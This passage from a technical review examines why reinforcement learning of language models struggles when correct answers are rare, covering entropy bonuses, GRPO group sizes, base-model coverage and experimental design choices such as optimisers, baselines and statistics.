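|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
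| Qwen2-1.5B, fine-tuned | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Comparisons within one model are the most informative. Qwen3-8B is the largest model in the table, but without fine-tuning it never produced the quotation and learned nothing.

The results are less clear when the starting probability is low but not zero. Qwen2-7B stayed on a plateau for about 40 updates before it improved. If the plateau's length is inversely proportional to the starting probability, as in a one-step problem with an exact gradient, Qwen3-1.7B would need about 290 updates, so it may have needed more training rather than a different method. Partial credit for similar text raised Qwen3-1.7B's final success rate to 48.8 percent, but raised Qwen2-1.5B's to only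 7.0 percent.

In a maze test, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of supervised pretraining so that models found a shortest path in anywhere from about 1 percent to 0.01 percent of attempts. GRPO with groups of 16 did not learn reliably at the low end, and at somewhat higher rates the result depended on the random seed.

The maze gives partial credit for ending near the goal, so even a group of attempts without a shortest path can change the policy. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, only about one group in 625 contains a shortest path, so nearly all updates reinforce other behavior. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' method gives more weight to rewards that few attempts reach, and it learned even from the lowest starting success rates.

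Neither of these studies tests the count of successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from a synthetic world with a simplified language, small models and one kind of decision. They used only GRPO and its variants, and did not try PPO or other kinds of reward.

Measuring q would also be harder in an ordinary language model. In the key-and-hammer game, the researchers know which action is right and can calculate its probability exactly. In most real tasks, correct responses take too many forms to list, so q has to be estimated by sampling. Estimating a success probability of 1 in 100,000 then takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than a standard run in their experiment uses.

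They did take a first step with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, using a version of the game in ordinary English. After one failure, the final model switched tools 95 percent of the time when its original preference for the usual tool was weak and 74 percent when it was strong. But it won only 60 percent of the games where the rules had not changed, and nearly all its losses came from replies that were not valid moves, so they could not run reinforcement learning on it or count its successful groups.

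## Checking the toys' predictions against language-model training

The toy problems suggest three predictions about training a pretrained language model. An ordinary entropy bonus should help little when correct answers are very rare. Sampling more attempts per problem should help the model find correct answers and keep producing them. Training should fail on a problem if the model never samples a correct answer to it. Language-model experiments mostly agree with these predictions, but they rarely measure the quantities that explain the toy results.

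### Entropy bonuses

Shen compared GRPO, GRPO with the ordinary bonus, and AEnt, which uses the clamped bonus, on two 1.5-billion-parameter models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with 16 attempts per problem. The other model, a version of Qwen previously trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was then trained on 40,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem. The table gives the average score in percent on six mathematics benchmarks, the score on one of them (AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems), and the GPU hours each method needed to reach GRPO's best score.

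| | Qwen: average | Qwen: AIME | Qwen: hours | R1-trained: average | R1-trained: AIME | R1-trained: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 8.3 | – | 50.3 | 22.5 | – |
| GRPO | 45.0 | 19.2 | 57 | 61.6 | 36.7 | 237 |
| Ordinary bonus | 45.2 | 16.7 | 49 | 62.5 | 34.2 | 215 |
| AEnt | 46.8 | 21.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 39.2 | 186 |

The ordinary bonus helped a little. It beat plain GRPO in 8 of the 12 comparisons, tied in one, and reached GRPO's best score in 9 to 14 percent fewer GPU hours. This fits the view of Mei and colleagues that the bonus helps mainly by speeding up optimisation.

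AEnt gained more, but about half of its average lead over the ordinary bonus comes from AIME. Each AIME score is based on 120 attempts, four per problem, so the five-point lead is only six more correct attempts. Shen also chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on these same benchmarks, and the table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

The clamping was also much milder than in the toy problem, where it removed at least 98 percent of the actions. In language-model training, it removed a quarter to a third of a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so the bonus still covered at least 100,000 tokens, as many as there are actions in the whole toy problem. The bias term in Shen's theory depends on the logarithm of the number of actions the bonus covers. Clamping halves this logarithm in the hardest version of the toy problem but lowers it by only about 3 percent here.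 The removed tokens normally hold almost no probability, so removing them hardly changes the entropy either. AEnt also adjusts its coefficient during training, but a version with a constant coefficient scored about the same. It is therefore unclear what caused the gain, and part of it may be due to chance.

Other studies have found that raising entropy does not reliably raise scores. Cui and colleagues (2025) saw no benefit from varying the ordinary entropy bonus and proposed two alternatives, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. Both restrict the updates that reduce entropy most, typically those to already likely tokens in successful attempts. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared these with an adaptive bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a target. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled 64 attempts per test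 problem, and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Entropy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |

Entropy was 17 times as high with the adaptive bonus as with GRPO at four updates per batch, but pass@1 differed by only 0.4 points. The bonus raised pass@64, but so did making one update per batch instead of four. Jin and colleagues also blocked updates to a few randomly chosen tokens in successful attempts. This gave a pass@1 of 44.9 and a pass@64 of 73.1, so even a random restriction produced much of the effect.

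*F-GRPO* compares an entropy bonus with a lower learning rate, using Qwen2.5-7B and groups of eight. The bonus raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 69.5 percent, and the lower learning rate raised it to 69.2 percent without a bonus. Each change raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.8 percent. We would expect such similar results if the bonus mainly slows the concentration of the policy's probability on answers it has already found, as the sample-based account of Shen's toy problem suggests, but similar scores do not prove a common cause.

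The entropy bonus did worse where successes were rarest. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 test attempts. Training with an entropy bonus and a drift penalty solved about as few of these problems as plain GRPO did. Entropy rose out of control early on, and the model did not recover. This agrees with Shen's result for a single optimal action but does not confirm Shen's explanation, because the theory concerns the policy that training converges to, and this training became unstable long before it could converge.

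A bonus can also reward differences in content instead of randomness in tokens. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, average the model's internal activations over a response to get a list of features, h. They then add a bonus to the reward in proportion to

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = cI + the sum of hhᵀ over all responses in the group.

Here, I is the identity matrix and c is a constant. Suppose three of four responses have the features (1, 0), the fourth has (0, 1), and c = 1. The three similar responses each get a bonus of 0.25, and the fourth gets 0.5. Because these bonuses differ, even a group in which every response fails changes the policy, although the bonus does not depend on earlier groups.

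On AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained one did with 256. It also kept up with the untrained model at large numbers of attempts, where the GRPO-trained model fell behind. These results support Shen's broader idea that a bonus should ignore meaningless variation, but they do not test the bias bound.

### More attempts per problem

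Liu and colleagues built their simulator in response to a stalled language model, then ran an experiment on that model. They continued training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of either 16 or 512. The last three columns give average scores.

| | Extra steps | Attempts (millions) | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
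| Groups of 16 | 535 | 10.4 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Groups of 512 | 107 | 11.2 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| Groups of 512 | 191 | 20.0 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With about the same number of attempts, the larger groups gained more on all three sets of tasks, but the difference was small. Over more than 10,000 test problems and with equal computing time, their pass@1 was 0.33 percentage points higher. Liu and colleagues report that this difference is highly statistically significant, but their test only accounts for variation between problems, and a second training run could differ by more than 0.33 points. On a few benchmarks, neither group size brought consistent gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 attempts may be too few for some of the harder problems.

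In the simulator, larger groups helped because fewer correct tokens went unsampled and lost probability. The language-model experiment does not measure this, and a simpler explanation for its results is that larger groups left more usable attempts. Training discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. It kept 62 percent of attempts with groups of 512 and 41 percent with groups of 16. Since the total attempts in the table are similar, this comes to about 7.0 million usable attempts for groups of 512 and 4.3 million for groups of 16.

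The run with larger groups also used eight times as many attempts per step, from a quarter as many problems. Liu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which would make it about 2.8 times higher in that run. The result is therefore in the direction the simulator predicted, but it does not confirm that the simulator's mechanism caused it.

*F-GRPO* comes closer to testing the mechanism. It trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes and tracked a fixed set of correct responses that had low probability before training. The last column shows how much the negative log-likelihood of these responses rose, so a higher number means that training made them less likely.

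| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Loss of rare correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.9 | 70.5 | – |
| 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

As in the toy, the loss of rare correct answers was greatest with groups of intermediate size, and pass@256 was also lowest there. This partly confirms the mechanism, because the experiment measures the loss directly, but it does not show that the loss came from updates that missed those answers. *F-GRPO* attributes the good pass@256 of the smallest groups to infrequent updates, yet groups of two still achieved about nine tenths of the pass@1 gain, so the policy must have changed considerably.

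With groups of eight, the focal weight, which shrinks updates on problems the model already solves, raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 percent. The lower learning rate alone produced 5.1 of those 6.2 points. On benchmarks outside mathematics, it produced only 2.0 of the focal weight's 7.4 points, so the focal weight does more there than slow training down.

These results are compatible with those from the text games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, although larger groups made success less likely in those games when the total number of attempts was fixed. To see why, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and the budget is 8,192 attempts.

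| | Groups of 16 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 512 | 16 |
| Groups with a success and a failure | 76 | 16 |
| Share of attempts in those groups | 15% | 99% |

Small groups provide almost five times as many useful updates as large groups, but large groups waste fewer attempts and make each update less noisy. In the text games, the model had to reinforce one rare choice many times, so the number of successful groups mattered most. Liu and colleagues' model had already received thousands of updates from small groups and had stopped improving, so it had more to gain from better updates and from problems that 16 attempts seldom solve. The *F-GRPO* comparison does not establish which group size works better, because its groups of 32 used four times as many attempts per problem as its groups of eight.

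### Problems that the model never solves

Problems on which every attempt fails are common in practice. Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 times on each problem in a widely used set of 17,000 mathematics problems, and it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them.

Prakash and Buvanesh studied this situation in a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint, and training used groups of five. A variant of GRPO and three methods meant to cope with rare rewards all earned no reward. All four methods worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

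The model failed because it gave correct paths too little probability, not because there were too many possible answers. A model that could copy out any one branch correctly would succeed one time in ten by choosing a branch at random. The same distinction between sparsity and initial success probability applies to the toys.

Two of the three methods are designed to reward progress within a failed attempt. VinePPO continues an attempt from several intermediate points to estimate whether success has become more likely. Here every continuation failed, so it measured no progress. The other method uses a helper model to estimate progress. Prakash and Buvanesh gave it helpers that already solved 65 or 85 percent of the large graphs, and 50 to 60 percent of the resulting signals were non-zero. The model still failed, and often produced endless repetitions. Non-zero updates are therefore not enough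 unless they lead towards a success.

Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes led to success on the large graph. The weaker helper had trained only on these smaller graphs, so most of its ability on the large ones came from transfer. Other small graphs led to the wrong habits. The model often explored only two branches of the large graph after practising on graphs with two branches, and it never learned to backtrack after practising on branches with two nodes. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which one will help.

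These experiments confirm the toy's mechanism, because the recorded rewards were zero, which makes GRPO's update exactly zero. They also show that a tabular toy underestimates learning when shared weights let the model learn the necessary steps from other problems.

Qu and colleagues found much less transfer between mathematics problems. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that it solved about 30 percent of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose faster at first but levelled off lower. They attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of training to keep improving the model on problems that already earn it rewards. When they paired one hard problem with one easy problem, learning on the hard problem slowed considerably if the easy one was unrelated, and much less if it was closely related.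 The difference from the graph experiment may therefore come from how much the easy and hard problems have in common.

Plain GRPO eventually solved about 6 percent of the hard problems, although the model had failed each of them 128 times. This is consistent with the toy, because a model with a 0.5 percent success rate on a problem has a 53 percent chance of failing it 128 times in a row, and training with groups of eight would still produce a success in about one of every 25 groups.

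Training directly for pass@k did not help either. If p is the success probability, the gradient of pass@k is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) × the gradient of p.

Near p = 0, this is k times the ordinary gradient, but the estimate is still zero when every sampled attempt fails. Larger values of k gave worse results.

Starting the model closer to the answer did help. Qu and colleagues gave it the beginning of a human-written solution, usually the shortest beginning that led to at least one success, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. Measured by pass@16, the model solved 10 percent more of the hard problems than with standard training, and it did so without the help. This resembles starting a combination lock near its last step. A one-step bandit cannot represent this remedy because it has no intermediate states.

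Qu and colleagues also tested why the learning carried over to problems without help. They suspected that the model learned to reach similar points on its own by rechecking the steps it was given. When they told it not to repeat or rework those steps, it did better on problems with help but worse on problems without it.

### Coverage by the base model

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* gives a theoretical reason why so many methods fail without an initial success. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi consider training that maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the base model. They define the coverage coefficient as the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

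(the response's probability under the optimal policy) / (its probability under the base model).

Suppose one response gets a reward of 1, all others get 0, and the base model gives the good response a probability of 0.00001. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy chooses that response almost every time, so the coefficient is about 100,000. This is also the average number of attempts the base model needs for its first success, and it equals Zhu and Nowak's n/m for a uniform policy with one optimal action among 100,000. With β = 0.2, the penalty is so strong that even the optimal policy chooses the good response only 0.15 percent of the time, and the coefficient is 148.

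Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove a lower bound for any algorithm that explores by sampling from the base model or from trained versions of it. In the worst case, the algorithm must either check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw on the order of as many samples as the coverage coefficient. The bound stops growing once the coefficient exceeds e^(1/(2β)), and it holds only when there are enough features.

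The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response, much like the hardest version of Shen's toy but with shared weights. A trained version of the model is unlikely to produce that response unless its weights are already nearly right. Whatever its bonus or update rule, the algorithm must either search blindly through possible weights, which takes exponentially long in the number of features, or sample from the base model until the response appears.

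Better exploration can still reduce the number of rewards the learner has to check. Their algorithm draws many responses but checks only those whose features differ enough from earlier ones, so the number of checks depends on the number of features and not on coverage. This helps more when a human expert has to mark each answer than when a program can do it almost for free.

The theorem links the toys to practice by showing that a hidden response remains hard to find even when responses share weights. But it assumes fixed features, and a language model's features change in training. It also describes the worst case for one prompt. Easier graphs gave Prakash and Buvanesh's model information that a single prompt does not contain, and the partial solutions in *POPE* let the model sample from a point where success was more likely.

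### Sharpening or discovery

If training depends on successes that the base model can already produce, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this "sharpening" by giving models many attempts per problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their results as showing that training often improved pass@1 but did not expand, and sometimes shrank, the set of problems solved within many attempts.

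Newer results show the same pattern. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. In the *F-GRPO* experiments, the untrained model had a higher pass@256 than models trained with groups of 8, 16 or 32. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites further studies showing that base models already backtrack and check their own work.

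*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) supports this account less strongly than it first appears to. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original errors came from a single answer to each problem, in which the model always picked its most likely token. Before training, the model could solve all 29 problems within 64 attempts. But single attempts succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average, so most of these successes were not rare, although a few problems took dozens of attempts. The experiment shows that training made these answers more reliable, but it gives little evidence about problems that the model almost never solves before training.

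By contrast, ProRL (2025) argued that much longer training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, and Liu and colleagues built their experiment on its successor. Their results show higher average scores, which could come from sharpening existing abilities or gaining new ones. Problems chosen because the base model never solved them provide stronger evidence. Prakash and Buvanesh's model went from no successes to solving the large graphs, *POPE* enabled a model to solve some mathematics problems that were previously unsolved, and the string-shortening model of Abdulsalam and colleagues learned problems that it had failed in 1,024 attempts each. In two of these three cases, training included easier related problems, and in *POPE* it included partial solutions. The evidence so far suggests that standard training on one set of problems mainly sharpens existing abilities, while suitable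 practice or guidance can lead to new ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* similarly argues that the problems that most require new reasoning give no reward, so training needs some outside structure before the model can learn from them.

People disagree partly because they define a new ability differently. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes the responses a model could in principle produce from those that appear in a finite sample. Training cannot add a response whose initial probability is exactly zero, but a softmax gives every response some probability, so this limit rules out very little. Whether an ability counts as new then depends on the number of attempts. If training raises the probability of solving a problem from 0.0001 to 0.9, the problem will usually look newly solvable in a test with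 256 attempts, because the base model has only a 2.5 percent chance of solving it. With 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve it, and the same change would count as sharpening.

Many attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck. Qu, in the study of operations on five-digit strings, warns about this for tasks with few possible answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniform guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time. Real models do not guess uniformly, but an untrained model with more varied answers could gain more from luck than a trained one that repeats the same answers.

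Average pass@k can also hide gains and losses that offset each other. The fall from 66.7 to 63.3 percent in *What Broke & Why* is a net change, so the trained model may have solved some new problems while failing on a larger number that it could solve before. To measure gains and losses separately, an experimenter would have to track each problem, with enough attempts to tell a real loss from bad luck.

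## Design choices that can decide the result

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish benchmarking, which ranks algorithms by performance, from scientific testing, which uses controlled experiments to find out why an algorithm succeeds or fails. In their survey of 144 empirical papers from a 2022 conference, 91 percent contained benchmarks and 35 percent contained scientific tests. A sparse toy problem is useful only for scientific testing, because a program that picks one number out of 100,000 has no practical use. The experimenter therefore has to change one thing at a time. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier tests for comparing different features in different environments, but even within one toy problem, changing one setting can change another.

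### Size, rarity and the shape of the start

Suppose an experiment compares a problem with 1,000 actions to one with 100,000. Each has one optimal action, and all starting logits are drawn from the same distribution. The optimal action's starting probability is then about 100 times smaller in the larger problem. With a uniform starting policy and groups of 64 sampled actions per update, the average wait for the first success rises from 16 updates to 1,563. If training fails on the larger problem, the cause could be the number of actions or the longer wait.

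The experimenter can change the number of actions without changing the optimal action's starting probability by choosing the starting probabilities first and setting each logit to the natural logarithm of its probability. The softmax function then returns those probabilities, so the optimal action can start at 0.0001 in a problem of any size. Actions that earn partial credit need the same care, because a fixed number of them makes up a smaller share of a larger problem. Shen's 500 suboptimal actions would be half of all actions in a problem with 1,000 actions but 0.05 percent in one with a million.

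The rest of the starting distribution matters too. Shen's policy starts with an entropy of about 11, while the policy that Choshen and colleagues built from translation logits starts at about 3. An entropy bonus raises the logits only of actions with probability below e^−H, which is 0.000017 at an entropy of 11 and 0.05 at an entropy of 3. If the optimal action has a probability of 0.0001, the bonus initially lowers its logit in the first case and raises it in the second. A bonus can therefore initially push the optimal action's logit in opposite directions in a nearly uniform toy problem and a pretrained model. To avoid this, the experimenter can copy logits from a trained model, as Choshen and colleagues did, or give most of the probability to about 20 actions.

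### Shared weights and several steps

To see how much a tabular policy's separate logits matter, suppose the 100,000 actions are the strings from 00000 to 99999, and the ten optimal ones all begin with 1234. A tabular policy has 100,000 logits, while a factored policy has only 50, one for each digit in each position. Under the factored policy, the probability of a string is the product of its five digit probabilities. Both policies start uniform, so each has an initial success probability of 0.0001.

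With GRPO, groups of 64 and a step size of 1, the first success raises the total probability of the optimal strings by about 1.3 percent in the tabular policy and 56 percent in the factored one. If the ten optimal strings were scattered at random, the factored policy's gain would be only about 7 percent. Testing both policies shows how much of the difficulty comes from the tabular policy's separate logits. With shared weights, the experimenter also has to report how similar the optimal actions are.

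A one-step problem also cannot test whether the learner works out which of many choices led to a success. The experimenter can add steps without changing the initial success probability. For example, a response could have 100 tokens, each chosen from ten options, and succeed if the tokens at four particular steps are all 7, whatever the other 96 are. A uniform policy then succeeds with probability 0.1^4, which is again 0.0001.

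If every step has its own logits, reinforcing the irrelevant tokens does no harm because it leaves the four important steps unchanged. It adds noise when all steps share one set of ten logits. A successful response then contains four required 7s and about 9.6 of each digit among the irrelevant tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the signal from one success is only slightly larger than the noise. A multi-step toy problem with separate logits for every step would not show this effect.

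### One rare success under two optimisers

The choice of optimiser can change the effect of a rare success by a factor of thousands. Suppose one attempt in a group of 64 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The learner subtracts the group mean, averages the gradient over the group and uses Shen's learning rate of 0.02. Plain gradient ascent then raises the successful action's logit by

0.02 × (1/64) × (63/64) = 0.0003.

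At this rate, the action needs about 2,250 successes to double its probability. If it starts at 0.0001, that takes around 250,000 updates.

Adam keeps two running averages for each logit, one of its gradient g and one of g². Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, set out its rules beside those of simpler optimisers. With the usual constants, and written for gradient ascent, they are:

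m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

logit ← logit + learning rate × m / (√v + a tiny constant)

Adam also rescales both averages early in training, because they start at zero. Dividing by √v removes most of the effect of the gradient's size, so a small gradient can cause a large step. The logit keeps rising for several updates after the success, because m still includes that gradient. The table shows the logit's total rise from a single success, assuming the action's gradient is zero in every other update.

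| Optimiser | First success at update 1 | At update 156 | After several thousand updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Adam, usual constants | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Adam, 0.95 in place of 0.999 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With Adam's usual constants, one late success nearly doubles the action's probability. A rarer action's first success tends to come later, so it produces a larger update. Adam therefore partly compensates for rarity, which distorts comparisons between rarity levels. Timing makes little difference in the last row, which uses the constant that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues chose for their text games.

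The effect of the entropy bonus depends even more on the optimiser. In Shen's problem with one optimal action, suppose the learner has not yet sampled an ordinary action whose logit started at 0. With a coefficient of 0.0007, the bonus raises that logit by less than a billionth per update under plain gradient ascent. Under Adam, with epsilon at its usual 10^−8, the rise is about 0.006 per update, enough to matter within a few hundred updates. Shen does not name the optimiser used for the toy problem, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

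Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain gradient descent matched AdamW in reinforcement learning of language models, though it needed a much larger learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, with responses of up to 3,000 tokens, the average scores were 55.8 and 55.6 respectively. They suggest this is because AdamW's scaling varied much less between parameters than in supervised fine-tuning, with a standard deviation about 22 times smaller. The result may not carry over to a sparse tabular problem, where the two optimisers can behave very differently because the gradients are extremely uneven, with most logits belonging to actions that have never been rewarded. A report should therefore list all of the optimiser's constants and repeat the main comparison with plain gradient ascent, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimiser.

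Omitted details have also changed results in larger experiments. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reproduce published scores for SAC on a simulated running robot. They came close to the reported average only after adding 10,000 initial steps of uniformly random actions. The original paper did not mention this phase, though several of its code examples included it. Adding it also improved the competing method.

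### Tuning and hidden knowledge

Trying more settings makes a method look better even when none of them helps. Suppose every setting of two methods has a 50 percent chance of success on each run, and the experimenter tests each setting with 20 runs. If the first method has five possible coefficients, its best setting will succeed in 63 percent of runs on average. If the second combines five coefficients with five clamping shares, the best of its 25 settings will average 72 percent, so the second method will appear nine points better.

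Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias. They recommend at least giving each method the same number of settings, then testing the winner with new random seeds. The new runs remove the inflated score, but the chosen setting may still not be the best. To account for this, they suggest resampling the original runs many times, picking a winner each time and reporting how much the winning score varies.

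If the coefficient is tuned separately at each level of sparsity, differences between levels may be partly due to the coefficient. In Shen's test, the ordinary bonus had a higher coefficient with one optimal action than with more than one. It would be better to run the same coefficients at every level and plot all the results. If the best coefficient is at the edge of the range tested, the range is too narrow.

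The clamped bonus also dropped a larger share of the actions as the optimal ones became rarer. In a real task, nobody could choose the share this way, because the number of optimal responses is unknown. Patterson and colleagues recommend including oracles, which use information a learner would not normally have, as reference points for judging other results. A clamped bonus whose share is tuned to the number of optimal actions is one such oracle.

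A fair version would use only the starting policy to set the share of actions kept, for example by keeping the smallest set that holds 95 percent of the probability. In Shen's toy problem, this rule would keep about 74,000 of the 100,000 actions, so the clamped bonus would behave much like the ordinary one. If the starting policy were peaked, the same rule could keep a few dozen.

### Baselines that do not learn

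A program that tries each of 100,000 actions once needs at most 1,563 batches of 64 to find the only optimal one, and about 781 on average. It can finish sooner by first trying the actions that are most likely under the starting policy. In Shen's hardest version, about 16,000 actions typically have a higher starting logit than the optimal one, so this program would find it after about 250 batches. Sampling from the starting policy in the same typical run would take about 960 batches on average. If a policy-gradient method takes longer than this search, the result shows only that the method is slow at searching a short list, not that the problem is hard.

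Patterson and colleagues list the lack of simple baselines among the common errors in reinforcement-learning experiments. In a toy problem, one such baseline is enumeration, which tries each action in turn without repeating any. Comparing it with policy gradients shows how much of the difficulty comes from the learner not keeping track of which actions have failed. Enumeration is impractical for language models because the number of possible responses is far too large.

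Another baseline samples from the frozen starting policy and keeps the best action it has seen. When the optimal action has a probability of 0.0001, finding it takes about 156 batches on average. If a trained policy needs 2,000 batches to make that action common, most of those batches go to reinforcing the action rather than finding it. A larger step size might then shorten training much more than a better exploration bonus, which would save little time.

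### How many runs

Averages are misleading when each run either finds the optimal action or misses it. If ten runs end with a reward of 1 and ten with 0.2, the average is 0.6, although no run ended with that reward. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw this kind of split in their text games. The experimenter should plot every run and report how many succeeded.

The 95 percent Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success rate runs from 27 to 73 percent for 10 successes in 20 runs, and from 40 to 60 percent for 50 in 100. A conventional significance test needs about 93 runs of each method to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing success rates of 50 and 70 percent. With 20 runs of each, the chance is about 25 percent.

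Many papers use the bootstrap instead, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs. Jordan, White and colleagues tested it on eight algorithms and 14 standard problems, treating the results of about 334,000 runs per combination as the truth. They concluded that researchers should not rely on it for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs per combination. The bootstrap fails completely when all runs end the same way. If all ten runs fail, every resample also contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval for the success rate contains only zero, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 31 percent.

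A small sample can also miss a rare outcome. Patterson and colleagues describe a standard learner that did very badly in about 5 percent of runs on one problem. About 60 percent of the time, a set of ten runs would not include this failure, and the experimenter would then overestimate the average and underestimate the variation.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals and the distribution of scores. It also proposes the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. This works well when there are occasional outliers, but it can hide rare successes. If 4 of 20 runs find the optimal action, the interquartile mean excludes all four, so it is the same as if every run had failed.

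Pairing runs, so that each method gets the same random starts, makes better use of a given number of runs. In Shen's toy problem, the starting logit of a lone optimal action is random, and its starting probability varies by a factor of about 50 across the middle 95 percent of runs. If each method gets its own random starts, one may get easier problems by chance. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random seeds for the problem and the learner, so that experimenters can give each method the same starts. They can then count how often one method succeeds where the other fails.

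### What to record

Average reward is a poor measure of a rare action's probability. If the rare action earns 1 and all others earn 0, raising its probability a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, raises the expected reward by only 0.0099. A single lucky sample moves the average of a batch of 64 by 0.016. In a tabular problem the experimenter can compute the exact probability from the logits after every update, so there is no reason to infer it from reward.

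Leaving out runs that end without a success makes the average time to the first success look too short. Suppose the true average is 1,563 updates and every run stops at 1,000. About 47 percent of runs will have had a success, after an average of about 450 updates, which is less than a third of the true average. A curve showing the share of runs that have had a success by each update avoids this problem.

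The horizontal axis should show the number of sampled attempts, because larger groups use more data per update. What else to measure depends on the question. For problems with many correct actions, Liu and colleagues recorded the total probability of the correct actions, the share of them that had become more probable since the start, and the largest drop in probability for any one of them.

When the optimum is known, researchers can measure more than reward. Jordan, White and colleagues compared exploration methods in a small maze with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. Besides reward, they measured how far each learned policy was from optimal across all states, averaging over 100 runs. This measure showed, as reward from the usual starting state could not, that methods that restarted the learner in rarely visited states improved the policy over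 more of the maze, but that no method came close to the optimum everywhere.

### Separating size from rarity

One experiment can combine these precautions to test whether having many actions makes an entropy bonus less useful, or whether the rarity of successful samples explains the failures. The first part keeps the initial success probability at 0.0001 and uses 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 actions. The second part keeps 100,000 actions and uses initial success probabilities of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The parts share one combination, so there are seven in total.

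Each problem has one optimal action with a reward of 1 and 100 suboptimal actions with a reward of 0.2 each. The remaining actions earn nothing. Each suboptimal action starts with probability 0.0005. When the optimal action starts with probability 0.0001, the exact gradient raises its logit only slightly faster than each suboptimal action's logit, by 0.000099 against 0.000095 per unit of step size. Sampling noise can then determine which action leads, so a bonus that delays commitment to one action could help.

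Training begins from either a flat or a peaked start. In the flat start, all worthless actions are equally likely. In the peaked start, 20 of them share 94 percent of the probability, which keeps the entropy near 3.4 regardless of the number of actions. The bonus coefficients are 0, 0.001 and 0.1 throughout. The table describes the first part of the experiment. Its last column gives the probability of the optimal action under the policy that maximises reward plus the bonus.

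| Actions | Entropy, flat start | Optimal action's probability if uniform | Optimal action's final probability, coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 11.4 | 0.00001 | 18% |
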